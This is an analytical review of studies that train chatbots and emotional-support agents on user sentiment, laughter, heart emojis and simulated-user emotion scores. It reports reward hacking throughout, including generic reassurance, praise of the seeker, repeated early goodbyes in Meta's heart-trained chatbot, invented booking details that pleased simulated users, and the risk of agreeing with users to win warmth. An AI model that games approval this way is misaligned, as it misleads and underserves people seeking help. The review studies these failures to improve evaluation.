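The question reward explains most of this. It gave half a point for a question word and another half for a question mark, regardless of how the user reacted. Making the user laugh is much harder and depends on the user. None of the seven signals directly rewarded long messages, so the length was probably a side effect of the inflated estimates. If the agent always estimates that some next token is valuable, it has no reason to stop.

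Jaques and colleagues then added KL control, which amounts to the penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues used, with a penalty strength $c$ of 2. For a single reply $y$ to a conversation $x$, the policy that maximises it has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/c}$$

Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's expected reward. If one reply's expected reward is a point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Gibberish starts with such a low probability that a moderate reward can't make it likely. Replies that were already plausible and earn high rewards gain the most probability.

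In casual chat, agents trained this way learned to offer pleasantries in a cheerful, polite and supportive tone. When a user wrote only a greeting, one agent replied that it was glad to see them and happy that they were not alone. The user thanked it and called this very nice, which a sentiment model would score as a success.

Jaques and colleagues didn't intend to produce this tone, but noticed it afterwards and devised counts of stock phrases to measure it. The supportive phrases include "you'll be fine" and "it will get better". Those words might comfort one distressed person and seem dismissive to another, and counting them doesn't show which effect they had. An agent trained to make users laugh scored as the most supportive and cheerful on these counts, although laughter remained extremely rare.

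The garbled questions were due to the small networks of the time, which had fewer than 100 million parameters, and a modern language model starts out far more fluent. The drift towards pleasantries could still happen with a modern model, because it happened even with the penalty switched on and requires only that users respond to kind words in kind.

### Better reactions, worse ratings

Paid workers chatted with the trained agents for at least three turns and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. KL control clearly helped. The best agents trained with it scored 14.67, compared with 11.91 for the plain Q-learning agent.

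A footnote reports that, compared with the language model the agents started from, training improved people's reactions but not the quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to rewards that don't cover everything that makes a conversation good. The appendix to *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), published a year later, gives the starting model's score as 18.59, well above that of every agent trained on the rewards.

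That follow-up repeated the experiment with 46,061 exchanges, a simpler starting model and 80 new raters, who chatted for at least six turns. The pattern was the same. Raters gave the starting model 16.03 and the best agent trained on the combined rewards 12.18, but a measure of positive reactions, including the user's sentiment and laughter, rose from 0.04 standard deviations below average to 0.10 above. Another version of the agent reached 0.25 on that measure and was rated lower still, at 11.30.

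Jaques and colleagues think repetition was to blame. The rating for diversity fell from 4.05 to 2.65, the largest drop on any of the five scales, and the trained agents repeated themselves more within and between messages. The researchers suggest that, with limited data, the agents relied on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

Live users therefore wrote more positively to agents that they thought were worse to talk to. This is direct evidence that the emotion users express and their own judgement of an agent can move in opposite directions. It doesn't prove that the same would happen in a support conversation, where people have more at stake than in a paid chat with a stranger's bot.

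### Which reward worked best?

In both studies, Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on one reward at a time, always with KL control. The table gives the total ratings. Their margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.3 points, so most differences within a column could be due to chance.

| What earned the reward | 2019 experiment | 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's response | 15.40 | 14.40 |
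| User's sentiment peaking after its low point | 13.60 | Not reported |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| User's votes for or against a message | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Agent asking questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Agent's own positive sentiment | Not reported | 12.05 |
| Agent avoiding repetition | Not reported | 15.48 |
| No reward (starting model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |

The 2019 column is the best evidence for rewarding sentiment, which beat every other reward, including the votes that users cast by pressing a button beside a message. Few people voted, although a vote seems more trustworthy because it is a deliberate opinion. Sentiment is available whenever somebody writes back, with no extra effort from them. That practical advantage would matter even more in a support service, where asking a distressed person to grade each message would be an imposition.

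The advantage over votes disappeared in 2020, when the user-sentiment agent's total was 14.40, against 14.53 for votes. Jaques and colleagues still describe the user-sentiment agent as having the highest quality. On the quality scale alone, it scored higher than the other rewards used to control what the agent or user did, at 2.60 against 2.53 for votes, but this difference means little with margins of error of about half a point. Its quality score was also close to the starting model's 2.65, and people rated it slightly more empathetic than that model, at 3.23 against 3.08. Most of its shortfall was in diversity and fluency, which a larger dataset or a better language model might fix.

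Users' votes also gave some independent support for sentiment as a signal. Before training the 2020 agents, the researchers compared 30 possible rewards with users' votes on the recorded messages. Messages that people had voted for tended to draw more positive sentiment and more laughter, while conversation length showed no such connection. However, these messages came from bots that had not been trained on this reward, so the connection may not hold for an agent that has learned to seek out positive sentiment.

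Rewarding a change in sentiment did worse than rewarding positive sentiment directly (13.60 versus 15.40), even though it looks more suitable for emotional support, where the aim is for someone to leave in a better state than they arrived. However, this result is only weak evidence about emotional support.

The reward depended on one yes-or-no fact about each conversation, which gives an agent little to learn from. People making small talk also have little distress to recover from. The measure is crude too, since a polite "thanks, bye" after a gloomy conversation could satisfy it.

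The agent rewarded for its own positive sentiment got the lowest rating in the 2020 column, yet it drew the most positive reactions of any single-reward agent, 0.14 against 0.05 for the agent trained on users' sentiment. Being consistently upbeat apparently drew pleasant replies more reliably than training on those replies did. In HappyBot's evaluation, the same kind of reward had made replies seem more empathetic than imitation alone. That is compatible with the low rating here, because HappyBot's raters saw one reply at a time, and cheerfulness becomes tiresome only with repetition. Jaques and colleagues' raters experienced the whole conversation and gave this agent 1.88 out of 7 for diversity.

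### Choosing a reply without retraining the agent

Pang and colleagues had far more data from BlenderBot's public users, and they used it more cautiously. Their system only chooses among 20 candidate replies written by BlenderBot, so no reply can become more than 20 times as likely as it was before. This firmly limits how far the system can drift from BlenderBot's original behavior.

Pang and colleagues count a joyful response only if it has at least five words, because sentiment and emotion classifiers do badly on very short messages and because such messages often mean that the person doesn't want to engage. For support agents, the rule has the further benefit of excluding the perfunctory "Thank you" that Kim and colleagues found scored so well, though a longer polite formula would still get through. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, the predictor was right 67.5% of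 the time, against 50% for guessing.

Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones in 200 conversations, with five workers voting on each pair. The chosen replies won 36.5% of the comparisons and lost 27%, a statistically significant lead of 9.5 percentage points. A language model also checked the replies for unwanted behaviour, and its answers matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. The table includes several other signals the researchers tried.

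| How the system chose the reply | Lead over BlenderBot (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual reply | – | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| Joy and at least 5 words expected | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 22.5% |
| Positive sentiment and at least 5 words expected | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 20% |
| At least 20 words expected | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Any response expected | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21% |
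| Most probable reply, no user signal | +3 | 16% | 7% | 16% |

Sentiment looks best when compared with the engagement signals a company might otherwise use. Choosing replies that would keep people talking made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest this may be because provoked users write back. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response halved the controversial replies and also reduced the unfriendly ones. These results give developers who must train on users' behaviour, and can't ask users how they feel, a reasonable case for preferring sentiment to time spent chatting.

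The rise in insincerity from 20% to 22.5% is about five replies in 200, too few to support a conclusion given the errors in the labels. The 9.5-point lead is also hard to interpret, because the instructions told workers that a good response is "sensible, engaging, and friendly", and a system that selects for joy has an obvious advantage on friendliness. Some of the lead may also come simply from choosing among 20 candidates. When Pang and colleagues compared the joy-based choice directly with the most probable reply, the joy-based choice won 33% of the time and lost 29%, a lead of only four points.

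As with HappyBot, the judges read single replies and did not talk with the agent themselves, so they could not have noticed it becoming repetitive. Repetitiveness was the main complaint in the live tests by Jaques and colleagues.

### When the bad mood is not the agent's fault

Pang and colleagues worry about the fall in controversial replies, because an agent that avoids them may also avoid serious matters, such as anger about social injustice and "unfortunate everyday situations." They did not test whether this happened. It would be a worse failure in a support agent than in a general chatbot, because seekers come to a support agent to talk about such situations. If questions about a bereavement or a lost job tend to bring sad answers, a predictor trained to predict joy will rank those questions below a change of subject.

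Sentiment rewards make more sense when the system is probably causing the user's mood. In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) worked on a telephone service that gives bus times. They labelled 517 turns from real calls and found 253 negative, 254 neutral and only 10 positive. With so few positive turns, the signal in practice detects irritation. Callers were irritated mainly when the system kept asking for something they had already told it.

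They trained the system with a simulated caller, whose sentiment they sampled from real calls at similar points. Completing the task earned 20 points and failing cost 10. Where a suitable sample showed signs of the caller's mood, the turn earned

$$-5\,p_{\text{neg}}-p_{\text{neu}}+10\,p_{\text{pos}}$$

instead of the usual charge of one point per turn. With extra penalties for repeated questions and interruptions, the success rate rose from 92.4% to 94.3%, and the calls got shorter. Only 36% of turns had a matching sample, and a version that filled the gaps with random ones still reached 93.8%. Accurate information about the caller's mood can therefore explain only part of the gain. Some of it may have come simply from making wasted turns more expensive.

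Two features of the bus service protect it from the problems a support agent would face. It rewards success separately from sentiment, so a system that pleased callers without finding their bus would lose points. Also, a caller's irritation usually means the system has done something wrong, whereas a seeker's despair may have nothing to do with the agent.

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a reward that addresses part of this problem by comparing several possible replies to the same message. It scores the emotion that follows each reply as +1, 0 or −1, then adjusts the scores relative to one another. If two replies to a grieving person lead to negative responses and a third leads to a neutral one, training favours the third, even though none of the responses was positive. The person's circumstances are the same in all three cases, so they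 don't affect the comparison. The method still scores a sad answer below a neutral one, and it provides no training signal when every reply leads to the same emotion. It also uses a simulated user, because it needs a response to each alternative and a real person can answer only one at a given point in a conversation.

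## Do simulated users give a better emotion signal?

A simulated user can respond to several versions of the same reply, as often as training requires. The language model that writes the seeker's next message can also generate a report of how the seeker feels, which can make the emotion classifier unnecessary. Several recent projects train agents on such reports. Their rewards depend on a language model's prediction of how a distressed person would react, rather than on whether a message contains happy words.

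### Asking a model whether the patient feels better

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, used ChatGPT in three roles, including a therapist and a patient. The patient starts with the emotion, problem and situation of a real ESConv seeker. Before each of the therapist's messages, a much smaller model called the planner picks one of ESConv's eight support strategies, such as asking a question or reflecting the patient's feelings. The therapist then writes a message that follows that strategy. Training changes only the planner.

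The third copy of ChatGPT supplies the reward. It reads the conversation and answers the question "Has the patient's issue been solved?" with one of four verdicts: the patient feels worse (−1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or the issue has been solved (1). Deng and colleagues collect ten verdicts after each exchange and average them. If the average exceeds 0.5, the conversation ends as a success and the average becomes the reward. Each earlier turn gets a reward of −0.1, and the conversation fails after eight turns without success. Despite the wording of the question, success doesn't require a solution, because nine verdicts of "better" and one of "solved" average 0.55.

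This judge has an advantage over a classifier that reads one message at a time. When a user ends an unhelpful conversation with a polite "Thank you", the judge can avoid mistaking it for positive emotion, because the rest of the conversation shows that nothing has changed.

In 130 test cases, a planner trained only to imitate human supporters' choices succeeded 95 times (73.1%), and reinforcement learning raised this to 110 (84.6%). ChatGPT with no planner succeeded 100 times, ten fewer than with the reinforcement-trained planner. Training and testing also used the same simulated patient and judge.

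Deng and colleagues checked both. The judge's verdicts closely matched human annotators' labels, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false labels) of 93.4 out of 100. But the annotators were labelling the feelings of simulated patients, from text alone. Agreeing with the person who has the feelings is harder, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used to estimate emotional intensity agreed only weakly with the ESConv seekers themselves.

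To check the simulated patient, annotators compared simulated conversations with the originals. They found the simulated user more natural in 36% of cases and the human more natural in 18%, with the rest tied. ChatGPT can't plausibly be more humanlike than real people, so the annotators were probably responding to fluency, which was part of their definition of "natural". The comparison doesn't test whether a real seeker would have cheered up at the same point.

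### RLVER's simulated seeker

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) went further and trained the language model that writes the replies, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B. The simulated seeker comes from SAGE, an earlier test of empathy in language models. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the seeker and is given a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation, and a hidden intention that the agent has to work out. For instance, a seeker might ask whether to quit her job when she really wants somebody to notice how hard she has been working.

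After each reply, the simulator first writes the seeker's private thoughts about it and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then writes the seeker's next message to fit the new score. The conversation lasts up to ten turns and ends early if the score drops to zero. If $e_T$ is the score at the end, the reward for the whole conversation is

$$r=\frac{e_T}{100}$$

A reward based on the final score suits emotional support better than one based on the next message. A question that brings out a bleak answer at turn three need not cost the agent anything if the seeker feels better by turn ten. (The method description also mentions using each turn's score in intermediate steps, which would weaken this advantage.)

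Wang and colleagues trained the model with two policy gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, while GRPO runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares each with the group's average. They trained versions with and without a thinking step, in which the agent writes a private plan before it replies. The table also includes two commercial models from 2025.

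| Model | Emotional support | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking step | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking step | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking step | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking step | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The model's score on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional support, rose from 13.3 to 79.2, which is a very large gain for a model of this size. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

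Training improved the agent much less in ordinary chat than in emotional support. The best trained model beat o3 by 16.5 points on support but trailed it by 20.9 in chat, where the same kind of simulator talks about everyday matters. If training had mainly taught the agent to understand people, its chat score should have improved more. Some of the gain on support is probably specific to how DeepSeek-V3 simulates a distressed person, since it was the default simulator in both training and testing.

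Wang and colleagues report that models trained without a thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". They don't count these replies, and they also credit the PPO version without a thinking step with strong, personalised suggestions, so not everything it wrote was generic. That version scored 61.7, about the same as o3. If much of its output was generic reassurance, the simulated seeker was rather easy to comfort.

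The best model also came to praise the seeker more and used what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy" over eight times as often, while advice stayed rare. They interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. It could equally mean that DeepSeek-V3, when it plays a seeker, gives higher emotion scores after praise and lower ones after advice. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because DeepSeek-V3 both produced the emotion scores and labelled the strategies.

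### Does a tougher simulator train a better agent?

If a simulated seeker is too easily comforted, an obvious remedy is to simulate a more difficult one. Wang and colleagues built a simulator that accepted the agent's approach 33.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the standard simulator, and revealed less about its emotions and needs. They then used PPO to train agents with each simulator and tested every agent with both.

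| Simulator used in training | Thinking step | Score with standard simulator | Score with harder simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harder | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the harder simulator produced worse agents, even when they were tested on that same simulator. This is probably because a weak agent almost never gets a good reaction from a reserved, critical seeker. If nearly every conversation scores close to zero, no reply stands out as better, and the policy has little to learn from.

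The top row also gives reason for caution about the headline result, because the best agent scored about 20 points lower when the seeker was less forthcoming, though the agent did not change. The comparison doesn't include how often real seekers accept a supporter's approach, so it is unclear which of the two scores better reflects how the agent would perform in real conversations.

### What does "verifiable" mean here?

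RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The term "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code to see if it works, without relying on anyone's opinion.

Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because the simulator derives each change through written reasoning about the seeker's persona, goals and conversation so far. They also describe the scores as deterministic, so the same conversation should get the same score each time. The written reasoning makes the reward easier to inspect than a classifier's score alone. If a developer notices that flattery keeps raising the score, they can look for the reason in the simulated seeker's thoughts.

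But the check never involves a person's feelings. A deterministic score can still be wrong, like a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy. "Traceable" would be a more accurate word, since the score can be followed back only to the simulator's reasoning.

Wang and colleagues cite a strong correlation between SAGE's results and the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire from research on therapy. This is evidence that the scores are not arbitrary, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for an agent trained to maximise the score. They also argue that these scores avoid the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. That argument is less convincing, because DeepSeek-V3 is also a learned model, and an agent can still discover what it overrates even if it gives readable reasons for its scores. They can largely rule out longer replies as a shortcut,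 since the best agent's replies grew longer only after its scores were already high.

### Separating mood from trust

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has its simulator keep two scores from 0 to 100, one for the intensity of the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the agent. It tracks both because a user's mood can improve without their trust in the agent increasing. The benchmark has 2,222 scenarios of four kinds, with 213 held back for testing. In "Support" scenarios, something outside the conversation has upset the user. In "Repair" scenarios, the agent has made a mistake and must win back the user's trust. In "Charm" scenarios, the agent starts a conversation with a stranger, and in "Defense" scenarios, it is under pressure to give up a boundary.

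Each scenario comes with three reference points, or anchors, for each score: where the user starts, a realistic good outcome, and a clear failure. If a score $x$ moves in the right direction, the agent earns the fraction of the distance it has covered:

$$f(x)=\frac{x-x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{success}}-x_{\text{start}}}$$

Movement towards the failure anchor gives a negative fraction in the same way, and the result is always between −1 and 1. The final reward is the average of the two scores.

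Suppose an angry user starts with negative emotion at 75 and the relationship at 15, and the success anchors are 30 for emotion and 50 for the relationship. If the conversation ends with emotion at 48 and the relationship at 29, the agent has covered 27/45 = 0.6 of the distance on emotion and 14/35 = 0.4 on the relationship. The reward is 0.5, which the results tables show as +50.

The agent gains nothing by going beyond the success anchor, which removes the incentive SUPPORTER's formulas created to be as positive as possible late in a conversation. The agent can earn full marks even if a bereaved user is still sad at the end. However, one language model proposed the anchors and another checked them, so the description "realistic" is based on model output, not on measurements of how far people recover in eight turns.

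### Giving credit to individual replies

A final reward can't tell the agent which of its replies helped. If a conversation goes well, ordinary GRPO makes every reply in it more likely, including any that upset the user. Zhu and colleagues use the simulator's running scores to fix this. For each turn $\tau$ they calculate

$$r_\tau=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{fall in negative emotion}}{100}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{rise in relationship}}{100}$$

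and set the credit for that turn's reply to

$$A_\tau=A+15\,(r_\tau-\bar r)$$

Here $A$ is the score of the whole conversation relative to others from the same scenario, and $\bar r$ is the average of $r_\tau$ over the conversation. Subtracting the average makes the adjustments add up to zero, so they only move credit between replies.

For example, three replies might earn 0.10, −0.05 and 0.04, with an average of 0.03. Their adjustments are +1.05, −1.20 and +0.15. If the conversation was one standard deviation better than the others ($A=1$), the replies' totals are 2.05, −0.20 and 1.15. Training makes the second reply slightly less likely, even though the conversation as a whole went well.

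Turn-by-turn credit makes a large difference to learning. The full method took Qwen3-8B, another small model, from −22.4 to +22.4, but without that credit the model reached only −4.9. The risk for support agents is that the adjustment counts only a reply's immediate effect, and the second reply may have been the painful question that made the later progress possible. Turn-by-turn credit therefore brings back part of the problem that a reward based on the final state avoids.

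| Scenes | Qwen3-8B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Support | −43.3 | +43.5 |
| Repair | −35.9 | +15.6 |
| Charm | +14.6 | +37.8 |
| Defense | −21.4 | +0.2 |
| Average | −22.4 | +22.4 |

### Would another simulator agree?

Zhu and colleagues trained the agent with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and then tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a different company. With the second simulator, the agent's average score rose from −23.7 before training to +16.6 after, about 90% of the improvement seen with the training simulator. The trained agent's score dropped most in Support scenes, the ones closest to emotional support, where it was 9.1 points lower than with the training simulator. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because comfort and warmth are more subjective than, say, admitting a mistake.

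The same agent improved from 16.3 to 28.7 on SAGE. RLVER's agent started at a similar level (13.3) and reached 79.2 after training on SAGE's own simulated seekers. The comparison is rough because the base models and training methods differ, and most EIBench scenarios aren't about support. Still, the difference between a 12-point gain and a 66-point gain suggests that much of RLVER's improvement came from training on the same simulator that scored it.

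Agents also ranked higher when the same model simulated the user. Qwen3-Max came third of 15 models with itself as the simulator and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with itself as the simulator and tenth with Qwen3-Max. An agent could presumably raise its score a little just by sounding like its simulator.

Human annotators then chatted with pairs of anonymous models in the same scenarios and chose the better one, giving more than 4,000 judgements. Their ranking of the models correlated fairly well with the rankings from the two simulators, Qwen3-Max (0.82) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.70), but the simulators' rankings correlated more closely with each other (0.93). For example, annotators ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, while it came fourth in one simulation and fifth in the other. Zhu and colleagues think annotators liked how it treated the problem as shared, with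 phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

This is the best human check on any of these simulators, but it covers only the 15 existing models, not the two that Zhu and colleagues trained. A simulator can rank ordinary models sensibly and still overrate a model trained to score well with that simulator.

### When the user wants the wrong thing

The Defense scenes are especially relevant to an agent trained to please. A seeker might insist that the agent agree her brother is deliberately ruining her life. Agreeing would probably make her warmer towards the agent immediately, so a reward based on her mood would reinforce agreeing. A good supporter would take her anger seriously without endorsing the accusation. In other experiments, agents trained on simulated approval have learned to manipulate users.

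EIBench's anchors allow for this. The user doesn't have to be happy about a refusal, only less frustrated and still willing to talk. Yet all 15 existing models scored below zero on these scenes, so the user ended up worse off than at the start. Models that comfort people well evidently don't always disagree with them well, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score in Support scenes (+56.5) but scored −14.6 in Defense. Some models refused rigidly and offered little comfort, while others wrote long, polite messages that missed the user's concern.

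Training brought Qwen3-8B up to +0.2, which leaves the user roughly where they began. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the reward formula includes only the user's emotion and the relationship, not whether the agent kept its boundary. An agent could raise both scores by giving in, unless the simulator's instructions make the user react badly to that. Existing models' low scores suggest that giving in was either rare or poorly rewarded, but a separate check on what the agent conceded would be better evidence.

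### Comparing replies to the same message

RLVER and EIBench reward the state in which the simulated user ends up. The reward in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* that compares several replies to the same message is called the "emotion advantage". If $m$ is the score for the emotion that follows a reply (+1, 0 or −1), and $\bar m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the alternatives, the reward is

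$$\frac{m-\bar m}{\sigma}$$

With six alternatives, a reply that leads to a neutral emotion when the other five lead to negative ones earns 0.83/0.37, or about 2.2. A reply that leads to a positive emotion when the other five lead to neutral ones earns the same. However, one wrong label among the six can also produce a reward of 2.2, and the simulator's emotion predictions had an average F1 score of only 52.1 out of 100 across seven categories.

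The experiments used an agent that finds trains, hotels and restaurants. When it was trained without any emotion signals, the simulated users' average sentiment was 0.327 and task success was 54.4%. Training on the emotion advantage alone raised sentiment to 0.404 but lowered task success to 49.0%, and the agent left out or invented details more often. Simulated users could apparently be pleased with replies that contained false information. When the reward also included task success, sentiment was 0.352 and task success was 58.0%, both higher than without emotion signals.

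With a different language model, the emotion reward alone slightly improved task success, so the damage isn't inevitable. But the experiment could detect the problem only because someone had defined a successful booking, and emotional support has no comparable outcome to check.

### Are simulated seekers easier to please than real ones?

Most of the evidence suggests that simulated users give a better emotion signal, although it comes from several kinds of conversation. The study closest to emotional support is *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (Heo, Jin and Jo, 2026), which trained a simulator on 8,868 Reddit conversations, many from forums where people discuss their problems. It kept the short, rude and resistant messages that other datasets tend to filter out. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the simulator's conversations with those of three existing simulators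 and preferred the new one about 70% of the time for natural language, authenticity and psychological plausibility.

Heo and colleagues then tested seven support models with the Reddit-trained simulator and two older, more cooperative ones. With the older simulators, the models all scored high and close together. With the Reddit-trained simulator, their scores for support skills dropped sharply and the rankings changed. The models kept apologising to resistant seekers and kept asking questions when seekers said little.

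The automatic judge could have given low scores just because the conversations were gloomy, so two clinical psychology students rated 60 of them by hand. On a five-point scale, they scored the models' suggestions 1.6 points lower with the new simulator than with an older one. This was a bigger drop than the automatic judge had found, so the models really were giving worse support. However, Reddit users write to strangers in public and may be blunter than someone who has chosen to talk to a support agent.

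In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), two participants with experience of peer support also found a simulated client unusually cooperative or emotionally stable for someone in distress. One objected that real people "don't speak in paragraphs". These are only a few opinions, and other participants found the client's emotions credible enough to keep talking.

Larger comparisons come from other fields. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, a role usually given to language models. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little real frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of complaining. They also rated the agent more generously than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of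 the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

Disagreement seems to vary more between models. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared each user's next message in real chatbot conversations with a simulated one. One GPT simulator reacted far less than real users to challenges to its stated position, and tended to repeat its request instead. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real behaviour. Too little pushback would be a serious problem for training a support agent, because a supporter sometimes has to question a belief, for instance that a friend's silence must mean rejection, and an agent can't learn to do so tactfully from a simulated user who hardly reacts.

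None of these studies gave the same support to real and simulated seekers and compared how much their moods improved or how often they said thank you. Simulated seekers are cooperative and give generous ratings, so it is plausible that they also cheer up too readily. But this is an inference, and nobody has measured the size of the error in the emotion score.

### Do the gains reach people?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for general-purpose assistants. They trained copies of the same small model against different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the language models that judged the conversations. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was that same language model, further trained on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT.

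In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance, even though its rewards had gone up during training. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1%. It also did well with simulators it wasn't trained with, while the assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when they were tested with the realistic one.

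RLVER and EIBench both use role-playing simulators, so this result is a reason to doubt that their scores predict performance with real users. Their simulators have much more detailed instructions, but Suh and colleagues found that adding personas improved the trained assistant on an automatic benchmark without closing the gap. The gap was widest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and small or absent in mathematics and coding. Emotional support is probably more like the open-ended tasks, although this experiment rewarded the quality of the assistant's answers, not the user's emotion.

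A test of the emotion advantage with people gave a mildly encouraging result. Paid users rated how they felt afterwards at an average of 4.22 out of 5 with the booking agent trained on both emotion and task success, and 4.05 with the version without emotion signals. The reported significance tests compare each agent only with an older system, which scored 3.86, so the 0.17 difference between the two may be due to chance. The users also typed much shorter requests than the simulator had. They did not try the agent trained on emotion alone, which had pleased simulated users most but completed fewer of their tasks.

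## How do agents raise the score without helping?

An agent can draw warmer reactions from people without helping them more. The best evidence from live use comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract heart emojis and tested them on the public. These versions received more hearts, but they also said goodbye more often and asked fewer questions.

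### More hearts, more goodbyes

Meta AI users can attach a heart to a chatbot message. Han and colleagues trained a small language model on a million conversations, some with hearts and some without, to estimate the probability that a message would get one. They then used that estimate as a reward in training a much larger model, Llama 3 70B.

The method resembles the look-ahead predictors used in HappyBot and by Pang and colleagues, because it rewards the agent based on a forecast of how a user will react. Han and colleagues list the sentiment of the user's next message among the signals a developer could use in place of hearts. But users press the heart button deliberately, whereas an emotion classifier scores whatever they write. Hearts are also rare, at about one message in 1,000, and most people who use a general chatbot are not in distress.

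Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or so later. Continued use is a reasonable test of whether people like a product, but it doesn't show that they feel better.

Training combined rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3), and hearts (a weight that differed between versions). The model wrote four candidate replies at a time and learned from the one that scored best, while a KL penalty limited how much the model could change. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

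| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.1097% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | – | About half the baseline | About half the baseline |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, at roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from below 1% to almost 19%, so its true gain could be close to zero. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain.

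Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The scores come from a model trained on the preferences of paid annotators and don't measure how much the users felt helped. Because the scale has no natural zero, the percentages mean less than the direction of the change.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which makes this experiment on a general chatbot more relevant to support agents. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its messages stayed about the same length.

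One published example compares two replies to a user who says their day is going badly. Both offer to listen. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of getting a heart leaves out that question and adds that tough times are temporary and that some resources might help. In another example, the user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, usually when the user's messages were unclear.

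### Did the goodbyes earn the hearts?

Han and colleagues attribute the goodbyes to users' tendency to give a heart when a conversation ends. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot could therefore raise its predicted score by ending conversations before the user was finished.

Goodbyes are the easiest change to count, but they can account for only a little of the 28% gain. If every extra message with "bye" in it earned hearts at twice the average rate and nothing else changed, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the overall rate of hearts by about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

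Some of the gain might also come from how hearts are counted. If a user gives one heart at the end of a ten-message conversation, the rate is one in ten. An agent that ends the same conversation in eight messages raises the rate to one in eight, a 25% increase, although the user is no happier. The published rates are per message, so readers can't rule this out.

Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. Their table gives some reason to suspect the moderate version too. It had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts, but over 60% of its increase in "bye" and apparently all of its drop in follow-up questions. The side effects seem to have appeared before most of the benefit, although this comparison is rough because the moderate version's gain is uncertain.

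None of this proves that users were worse off. A warm goodbye at the right moment is polite, and people looking for companionship may have preferred the cheerful versions. But we can't tell from the extra hearts whether they did, because hearts would also increase if the chatbot had only become better at writing messages that people like to heart.

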